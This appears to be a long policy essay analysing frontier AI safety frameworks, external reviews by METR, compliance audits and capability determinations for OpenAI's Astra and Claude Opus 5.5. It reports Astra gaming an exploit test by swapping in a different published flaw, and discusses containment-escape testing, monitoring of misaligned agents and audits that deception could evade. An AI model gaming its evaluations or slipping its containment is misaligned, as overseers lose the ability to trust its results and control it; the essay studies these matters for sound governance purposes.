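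Anthropic also made the threshold harder to reach shortly before the August report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), AI capabilities had to improve at double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate Anthropic had observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

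Suppose that before AI contributed much, models improved by at most 10 points a year on some index. Without AI's help, progress would by now have slowed to 6 points a year, but with its help the rate is 13. That is more than double 6, so it would satisfy the doubling test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 20, double the earlier maximum.

Anthropic explains in its changelog that it made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well continue at a steady pace instead of taking off. This is a sensible account of the danger, but the change took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the change to avoid a review, and it had already invited METR to study its research.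 Still, the company could redefine the event that triggers outside scrutiny without an outsider's agreement.

Anthropic has other reasons to be slow to declare a model highly capable. If it does so with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, the policy commits it to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The same determination can therefore both require a review and reduce Anthropic's lead. If the duty to seek review were based on a release date or a fixed schedule, review would no longer depend on that determination.

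McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. If the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold, its next Risk Report could be the first to require a full review. That report is due between November 2026 and February 2027, three to six months after the last one.

### The veto in October

Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their October review and to redact any part of it. These rights appear to conflict with the policy's promise that confidentiality would be the only restriction on what reviewers publish.

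Anthropic did not use these rights. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, though it made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may choose softer words from the start, and readers would have no way to tell. There is no sign that METR did this, and it disclosed the veto so that readers could consider the possibility.

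Anthropic probably didn't break its policy. The policy requires the "full external review process" when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and applies the same procedures when the Trust asks for a review. Anthropic had concluded that it had no such model, and METR doesn't mention a request from the Trust when it describes the terms of its work. The October review was most likely voluntary and outside those procedures, which would fit METR's description of it as lightweight.

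The promise about publication can also be read to cover all external reviews, since it refers to "external reviewers" and appears under a heading that covers external review in general. An ordinary reader who saw METR publish a review of a Risk Report would reasonably assume that the promise applied. If Anthropic wants to keep a veto over some reviews, it should say so in the policy.

On the narrower reading, Anthropic's determination about automated research affects whether a review takes place, what it covers, and how freely the reviewer can publish. If Anthropic had decided in August that its models were highly capable, and the report had been significantly redacted, every chapter would have needed a reviewer with the promised freedom to publish. Instead, METR worked on misalignment under a veto, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its work on chemical and biological weapons.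 Only the reviewer of the chapter on automated research had terms close to the policy's. For that review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Some of METR's earlier arrangements required company approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, although that pilot study did not. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future work to have different terms. METR has since gained access inside Anthropic under an agreement that doesn't let the company veto its findings on risk.

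### Is it enough to call it an experiment?

Anthropic defends the clause by saying that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and that it is "approaching it as an experiment". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes in version 3 more generally as necessary for flexibility. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

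thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had little patience with that flexibility. He argued that since Anthropic can change the document at any time, its central principle is trust, and he called it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. On external review he simply noted the words about working towards a practice. He also pointed to a tension with Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. If these describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, then a company that does less is presumably not doing enough.

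Anthropic recommends that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but within Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and the outside reviewer comments afterwards. Anthropic can reply that it would accept the stricter rule if its competitors had to follow it too. This is a fair answer where the rule might force a long pause, but a review by METR would burden Anthropic far less than a pause, so it could adopt that part of the rule by itself.

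Version 3 does contain some commitments, so Thezvi goes too far in claiming that it has none. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and since April it has had to arrange a review if the Trust asks for one. Anyone can see whether it misses a report, and the trustees would know if it refused a review. But Thezvi is right that Anthropic could remove both duties by amending the framework.

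thezvi later became more positive about the reports themselves, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. His two opinions are compatible, because one is about what the text guarantees and the other is about what Anthropic has done so far. The company has also done more on outside review than the text required.

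Because external review is an experiment, it makes sense to leave some details unsettled. In early 2026, nobody knew how long a reviewer would need or how much data they would ask for. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. METR and SecureBio have done most of the known reviews, and requiring a full review of every Risk Report, as often as every three months, might overwhelm them or lead Anthropic to hire a worse reviewer.

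But the reviews have now shown that METR can criticise an assessment severely without publishing Anthropic's secrets. Deeper access also produced a more specific disagreement in November than the lightweight review apparently did in October, and thirty days looks too short. Anthropic could write a firmer clause that gives reviewers more time, starts them earlier and guarantees their freedom to publish in voluntary reviews as well. A shortage of reviewers would justify covering one chapter at a time, but not a veto.

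### What OpenAI and Google have instead

OpenAI has no comparable clause, but its Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group seek independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives. The group considers any such opinions before making its recommendation on a release. OpenAI suggests that the experts would have deep knowledge of a field such as biology and might not know much about AI.

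The option's one clear advantage over Anthropic's clause is that an expert can warn the group of a mistake before release, while a reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report may be commenting on a model that millions of people already use. The option is far weaker in most other respects. The group can decide not to ask anybody, and OpenAI doesn't commit to giving the expert the whole argument, publishing the opinion or explaining any disagreement with it. OpenAI also has no body like Anthropic's Trust that could insist on a review.

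At Google, an internal body decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Neither company promises that an outsider will read its finished risk assessment and be free to publish an opinion on it.

The companies do somewhat better in practice than in their written frameworks. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot study of early 2026, in which METR assessed the risks of misaligned AI agents working inside the four companies. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of its outside assessors' advice on gpt-oss. Anthropic's clause on external review doesn't require it to give its reviewers that kind of explanation.

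A company could combine the better parts of these arrangements. An outside reviewer could read the finished risk assessment before the chief executive approves it, as OpenAI's experts may do for the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewer could then publish on the terms in Anthropic's policy, and the company could reply in writing, as OpenAI did over gpt-oss. The review would delay the decision by a few weeks, or longer if METR's recent pace is typical. That delay matters to a company racing its competitors, but Anthropic could shorten it by starting the review on an early draft, as METR did with the sabotage report in February.

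## Who checks whether a company followed its own framework?

A reviewer like METR can judge whether the argument in a Risk Report is sound without learning whether the company met its deadlines or obtained the approvals its framework requires. A compliance review checks for that. Anthropic promises to commission one from an outsider about once a year, while OpenAI promises a yearly assessment of its own. Neither company promises to publish the result.

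Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risks. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, or breach a demanding one without harming anyone.

### What a security certificate covers

Testing a model reveals very little about whether the company followed its procedures. Security certification reveals more, because the auditor reads records and checks whether the company's controls work. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm examines those controls over several months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company has a proper system for managing information security. OpenAI's governance framework cites both as security assurance, alongside penetration testing, in which hired attackers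 try to break in.

If a framework requires a company to protect its model weights, an auditor's finding that only authorised staff can access them is evidence of compliance. But that auditor has no reason to check whether the company ran its biological tests on time or whether the right people approved a release.

Even on security, a certificate gives assurance only about the systems it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to obtain any SOC 2 or ISO reports and then confirm that they cover the environments where the company trains its models. A certificate could cover the service that customers log into but not the computers that hold the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn about this mismatch, since a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. Outsiders often can't check the scope in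 detail, because technology companies tend to advertise the certificate and show the full report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### What the companies promise

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it will commission a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The clause's best feature is that the review is due regardless of what Anthropic concludes about its models.

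Anthropic chooses who conducts this review. Its rules for reviewers of Risk Reports, which forbid financial interests in the company and require the Trust's approval, don't apply here, so Anthropic could hire a firm that sells it other services. The policy doesn't specify what records the reviewer may see, who receives the report, or whether Anthropic must respond to it.

On paper, Anthropic's staff have a clearer route to the board than outside reviewers do. Anthropic must investigate any employee's report of a possible breach of the policy and update the board on such reports every quarter. It must also promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

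By May 2025, Anthropic had promised to have third-party reviews, so at least one should have been due by November 2026. But the policy doesn't require the company to publish the findings or even confirm that a review took place, so if Anthropic said nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had skipped the review or kept it private.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose work the compliance reviewer would be checking, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The reviewer could give an independent opinion on questions such as whether the policy allowed Anthropic a veto over METR's October review, as long as Anthropic didn't require the reviewer to adopt the officer's interpretation.

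OpenAI promises to complete a Framework Assessment at least once every 12 months, in which it considers whether its governance framework is adequate and needs updating. The company conducts this review itself, and the review mostly covers adequacy. Adherence comes up only in connection with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't adhered to its commitments under the code, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan and update the framework "as appropriate". OpenAI also mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", but no outside reviewer for them.

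Material updates to the governance framework go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The public could therefore learn that OpenAI had changed a rule without learning that it had broken the old one. The yearly assessment covers only the governance framework. The duty to halt development of a model at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so the assessment needn't examine whether OpenAI met that duty with Astra.

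G42's promise, as worded, is broader than Anthropic's because it doesn't limit the external reviewer to checking procedure. When G42 launched its framework in February 2025, it appointed a governance board under its chief responsible AI officer (The National, 2025). It also announced internal governance audits and annual external reviews "to ensure compliance". G42's summary of the framework promises annual transparency reports but doesn't say whether they will include the reviewer's findings. METR and the non-profit SaferAI helped G42 write the framework, so a sceptic might prefer that someone else check compliance with it.

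| Company | Promise | Who appoints the reviewer | Who receives the report | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Outside review of procedure, about once a year | Anthropic | Not specified | No duty to publish |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Its own assessment, at least every 12 months | No outside reviewer | Not specified, though two boards oversee material updates | Only material changes to the framework |
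| G42, announcement and summary | Annual external review | Presumably G42 | Not specified in the summary | Annual transparency report, contents unclear |

Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and Homewood and colleagues named only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to outside compliance reviews. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI weren't named, but they may promise such reviews now, because the paper cited only the most notable cases and both Google and xAI have since issued new versions. Still, weak compliance checks seem to have been widespread. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025, seven got zero for involving even an internal audit team.

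### The lapses of 2024

The four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 differ in how easily an outside reviewer could have found them. A reviewer who compared the company's records with its policy would easily have found the evaluations that finished three days late and the replaced autonomy tests.

The missing test techniques would have been harder for an accountant to catch. They included chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and keep the best attempt. Anthropic had disclosed these gaps in an internal report, but an accountant might not have known that leaving out such techniques can make a model look weaker than it is. Checking the sixfold safety margin would have required still more expertise, because Anthropic believed its methods couldn't predict such a margin with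 confidence.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording about the autonomy tests, and replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement for informal estimates. For the missing techniques, it began tracking gaps systematically. Its reasons were reasonable, since the three extra days had let staff improve the tests and a tight deadline can encourage rushed work. But a reviewer in the following year could have reported better compliance partly because Anthropic had less to comply with. A compliance review would not assess whether six months is a safe interval, because the clause on these reviews excludes "substantive outcomes".

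A purely procedural review could also have missed METR's most serious criticism of Anthropic's work, that the February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A procedural reviewer would have checked whether the report covered the required risks and whether the chief executive approved it, and could have found that both were true. The reviewer could also confirm that Anthropic had made a determination about its models in August, but wouldn't assess whether it was right.

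A procedural reviewer still has plenty to check. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, disclose every redaction, and brief the Trust regularly. Outsiders can't check most of these requirements, but a reviewer can check all of them from records.

### How a company could organise a review

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer for voluntary reviews on their expertise, reputation and ability to handle secrets. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do well on everything except knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology but have small staffs and no record of compliance reviews. Law firms have experience of internal investigations, and legal privilege may protect their findings from disclosure, which would benefit the company more than the public. Homewood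 and colleagues favour having an accounting firm lead the review, with an evaluator as subcontractor.

It sorts the evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- **Procedural:** internal reports, approval emails and request tickets.
- **Operational:** staff interviews, and watching a process from start to finish.
- **Technical:** evaluation results, system logs and the models themselves.

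The reviewer also has to turn the framework into questions with clear answers. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe, will remain accurate after release. That is hard to judge directly, so a "control framework" breaks the promise into smaller checks, or controls, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether the company reviews its threat model every quarter, and whether staff meet to discuss the case after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of these controls and marks each one yes or no. This makes the results clearer, but controls take time to write and can become rigid, and a company could pass every check even if its safety case were wrong.

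The paper combines these options into three packages. In the minimalist one, an accounting firm reads structural evidence at a time that suits the company. The company then announces that a review took place and doesn't delay any actions. In the middle package, the reviews are annual, an evaluator joins the team, and the reviewers also read procedural evidence and interview staff. The company publishes the overall result, shares a summary with governments and important customers, and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed failings in a few key areas. The comprehensive package adds technical evidence and a public summary report.

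Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two packages for a first review. The minimalist one looks too weak to be much use, because board minutes and organisation charts would probably not have revealed even the three-day delay unless somebody had already told the board. Anthropic's clause is firmer on timing, but an even weaker review could meet its other requirements, since the company doesn't have to announce the review.

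A drawback of annual reviews is that staff may behave better for a few weeks when they know a reviewer is coming. The paper suggests taking advantage of this by tying some reviews to events such as a planned release, when good behaviour matters most. Companies would probably resist, because a review before a release can delay it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond compliance. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues are particularly concerned about audits that are accurate about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might confirm that the flagship model is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal version. Or the company might loosen a filter after the audit, so that the findings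 no longer describe the product people use.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs and dates below are its rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels are based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
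|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; model access and limited internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper model access, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
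| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception involving compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

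For compliance, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reads decision records and asks staff how things work in practice, and could conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading ones. AAL-4 is meant for extreme cases, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

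They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's research drew on much more internal data and seems closer to AAL-2 in depth, but it focused on one kind of risk. Neither was designed to check whether Anthropic had followed its whole policy.

### Leaks, costs and scarce auditors

A reviewer who can read a company's internal records can also leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The danger is real, but the count alone doesn't show how often outside reviews lead to leaks. Banks and defence contractors already manage the problem with supervised reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and limits on what each person can see. A procedural review also needs far less sensitive material than a model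 test, since dates, minutes and approvals can prove most of what it covers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, which would discourage unnecessary secrecy.

Audit fees shouldn't deter a leading developer, since even an AAL-2 audit at a few million dollars would cost far less than training a frontier model. The time required from senior staff and lawyers is probably a heavier burden. A small company could struggle because some of the costs don't shrink with the size of the business. An internal review before the audit can save time by resolving easy problems.

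Vague commitments are harder to check than precise ones, as two clauses quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show. Meta promises security protections for models at its Critical level "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and a reviewer would struggle to prove a breach of that. xAI commits to a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the results can check whether xAI met that threshold. But a precise standard isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

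Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones, so that a company states what would make it consult an expert instead of saying only that it may consult one. They also suggest asking reviewers to list every commitment too vague to assess. The list would take little work to produce, and publishing it would embarrass the company, which might do more to improve the next version of the framework than a pass mark would.

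Staff may also withhold information from reviewers. Some will fear retaliation, and others may worry that admitting the company knew of a danger could help prove negligence in court. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protections reduce the fear of retaliation more than the fear of legal liability. Staff might answer more frankly if the company keeps the review private, which is the best argument for some confidentiality. That argument would justify withholding interview notes, but hardly the overall result.

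The shortage of qualified auditors mainly affects the technical questions, for which an accounting firm would have to bring in an evaluator. Keeping that evaluator independent is hard. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who also sells model evaluations to the company has a conflict of interest, but the evaluators with the right expertise are the most likely to be doing such work already. Accounting firms also have an incentive to please large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

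Their remedy is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could take away a careless auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could win auditing business, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding the field, although the proposed body could also discipline their own employers. Building it would take time. In the meantime, a company could let its board's independent directors choose the compliance reviewer and publish the reviewer's own summary.

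## What must companies publish about capability determinations?

Most outsiders have to judge a capability determination from what the company publishes, because they will never see the minutes and approvals that a compliance reviewer reads. Anthropic makes the firmest promises to publish, including for some models that it uses only internally. Most other companies either promise to publish something when they launch a model or say only that they may publish.

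To check a determination, a reader needs the exact wording of the threshold, a description of the tests, the results, and the rule that connects the results to the decision. For example, the rule might be that beating four experts out of five counts as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. It also helps to know who made the decision and whether any outsider who saw the evidence disagreed.

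In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, and how they drew out the model's full ability. They should also report the model's performance in detail, compare it with a baseline such as human experts, and explain how they interpreted the results. That explanation should include what result would have changed their minds, how long staff had to consider the evidence before release, and any notable disagreement. Companies often leave out these last three details, although they take only a few sentences and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

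### What the companies promise

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where applicable, whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for them. It must document its evaluations, give its reasoning, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also review its past conduct, including notable departures from the safeguards in its last report and decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports.

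The main omission is a standard, set in advance, for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show this. That is understandable when tests go out of date so quickly, but it means readers can judge whether Anthropic's argument is persuasive without being able to check that the company followed a standard it had already set. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish the objections that staff raised to a draft.

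Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish separate analyses of significantly more capable releases and certain riskier internal models. For the internal models, the 30-day deadline runs from Anthropic's determination rather than from when staff start using the model, so a slow determination would delay publication. But OpenAI has made no comparable promise that covers internal models as clearly.

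OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to important agents that the company uses only internally, but OpenAI promises to publish information only about "major deployments", a term the framework doesn't define. OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing for these deployments, its evaluations in each risk area, and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a model still in development has reached a threshold, even the Critical one. OpenAI therefore went beyond its promise on 7 August, when it told the public about Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

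OpenAI must make a public disclosure in one other case. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change and shares information to show that it is still more protective than the competitor.

Under its governance framework, OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. Every six months it also decides whether to update the formal report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The clause includes no commitment to make an updated report public. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they might get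 around the company's oversight.

The other companies promise less detail. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft said it would publicly share a model's capabilities, relevant evaluations and risk classification, and Amazon said it would publish information about its safety evaluations when it launched a frontier model. Meta planned to keep sharing information through model cards and research papers, while xAI said only that it may publish certain results. Google's clause on sharing test results, discussed earlier, covers sharing with governments, not the public.

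| Framework | What the company offers to publish | When | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Evaluations, reasoning and conclusions about thresholds | Every 3 to 6 months, plus separate analyses of certain models | Yes, if Anthropic finds much greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Evaluations and reasons for deployment | For "major deployments" | No clear promise |
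| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Details of risk assessments | At launch | In some cases |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Capabilities, evaluations and risk classification | No fixed schedule | No specific promise |
| Amazon, 2025 | Information about safety evaluations | At launch | No specific promise |
| Meta, 2025 | Information in model cards and papers | No fixed schedule | No specific promise |
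| xAI, 2025 | "May" publish certain results | No fixed schedule | No specific promise |
| Google, version 3.1 | Aims to inform governments of unmitigated, material risks | When Google identifies such a risk | Possibly, but only to governments |

### Could anyone check that Astra was Critical?

OpenAI's system card for Astra is long and detailed, but OpenAI doesn't say which condition of its Critical threshold the model met. Under the published threshold, a model can qualify either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by devising a new kind of attack. OpenAI's plain-language summary is closer to the first condition, but it replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to meet.

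The card explains the automated tests well. ExploitBench, for example, covers 41 known flaws in V8 and gives credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. OpenAI also gives a good example of why it didn't trust Astra's perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead, which the score alone would not have shown.

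The best evidence comes from tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

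These results fit the threshold's wording better than any benchmark score, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because the flaws may not have been fixed. That is a good reason for now, but it will become much weaker once the makers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI could then name the products so that the makers could confirm its account.

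In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This may not contradict OpenAI, since "fully hardened" could be a higher standard than the framework's "hardened", but the card doesn't define either term precisely enough to tell. It's also debatable whether a browser and an operating system, together with Irregular's findings, amount to "many" critical systems.

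The doubt is fairly harmless here because OpenAI chose the more cautious answer. It would be much more troubling if OpenAI had emphasised Irregular's failures and declared Astra below Critical on the same evidence. The framework allows "holistic judgment", so it's hard to say that this would have broken any rule.

OpenAI sets a warning score, which it calls an indicative threshold, in advance for each automated evaluation. In the system card, it states these thresholds for its biological tests but not for its cybersecurity tests. On Sandbox Bench, a new test of breaking into the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. Without the threshold, readers can't tell whether OpenAI considers 10 a worrying number. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% on fixing bugs from real research experiments, which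 was below the threshold for High. It doesn't state that threshold, so readers can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by eight.

OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough for launch. It doesn't report a vote or any disagreement in the group. Outside findings are easier to find because the card includes results from Irregular, SecureBio and UK AISI. In its contribution, AISI also gives readers a necessary caveat, that it had limited testing time and couldn't complete some of its planned work.

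An ordinary customer can't repeat most of the cybersecurity tests. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders. Outside researchers could run the public benchmarks, but they would need special access to learn much about what the model can do.

OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected a misconfigured health test, removed a comparison chart and added more about the limits of its alignment tests. Keeping a log is good practice because someone who relied on the first version might otherwise never learn that a figure had changed.

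### What does "cannot rule out" mean?

The August announcement about Astra was a precautionary determination. After a few days of strong results, OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, though it hadn't shown that it was. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, for risky or misaligned actions. OpenAI called the model Critical only in September, after further tests.

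A company can make a precautionary determination quickly. Proving that a model can do something dangerous may take months, and in biology it may require laboratory studies with human volunteers. A company that waited for proof might run or sell a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold even without direct evidence that they had.

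But readers learn less about the model from "we can't rule out that Astra can do this" than from "Astra can do this". The weaker statement depends partly on the quality of the company's tests, since a company with poor tests might be unable to rule out very much.

OpenAI describes Astra's biological rating in two different ways in the model's card. At the start of the section on its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it determined that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. Further down, it explains that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies could change this conclusion. Someone who read only the first statement would think the evidence was stronger than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published at launch, doesn't mention the biological rating.

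Four tests inform the High rating. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated upper estimates of the model's knowledge by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
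| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts three of the four scores as above their thresholds. Because it published the details, readers can see that the tacit knowledge score is above 80% only if refusals count as correct. Otherwise, only two of the four scores are above their thresholds. OpenAI also thinks that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to reveal much about differences in ability. Without those two tests, one score is above its threshold and one is below. I don't think this makes the High rating wrong, but it does make "precautionary" an accurate description.

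Readers can also check the comparisons with humans. The virology threshold is roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert among 36 virologists. The TroubleshootingBench threshold is less certain because it comes from only 12 scientists. In a separate test by SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, Astra scored 57.8% after the questions it refused were excluded, reassuringly close to OpenAI's figures. STREAM calls for roughly this kind of reporting, and the cybersecurity part of the card would be better with more of it.

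OpenAI also concluded that Astra needn't be treated as Critical in biology, which requires stronger evidence. It relied on four tests of skills related to designing pathogens, and Astra fell short on all of them. On one, predicting how well variants of a viral shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says that setting a threshold was difficult for the other three, and it calls its choices preliminary. It also regards test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Low scores on these four tests can therefore suggest that Astra is below the Critical level, but how strongly depends on how well the tests represent the real task.

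Precautionary ratings can also become routine. Once a company has built the safeguards for a threshold, it gains little by proving that its next model falls below that threshold, so it may give every later model the same rating. Readers then can't tell from the rating whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, which makes publishing the scores more important. Companies could also state whether they have demonstrated a capability, failed to rule it out, or ruled it out.

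### What could outsiders check about Claude Opus 5.5?

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the novel threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

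The first finding added few obligations for Anthropic, because it had already promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Outsiders can check some of what follows from the finding by trying to get past the public model's safeguards, for example through the bug bounty, and reporting whether they succeed. They can't easily check the finding itself, because the safeguards are meant to block the answers that would prove it. But if Anthropic was wrong, it was probably too cautious.

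The second finding, that Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold, matters more. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to extend its protections to more uses of the model and to share the most worrying routes to an attack with policymakers. An outsider would therefore want particularly good evidence for this finding.

The threshold's wording makes such evidence hard to produce. The threshold is met if the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes design, test, formulate and spread a new agent without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Nobody can safely test this directly, so Anthropic has to rely on narrower tests and expert judgement. A reader can check whether Anthropic's argument covers every stage, but the policy doesn't specify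 what results would meet the threshold.

Anthropic revised the novel weapons threshold on 26 May 2026. Earlier determinations that a model did not meet the threshold used the previous version, so they are not directly comparable with the determination for Opus 5.5.

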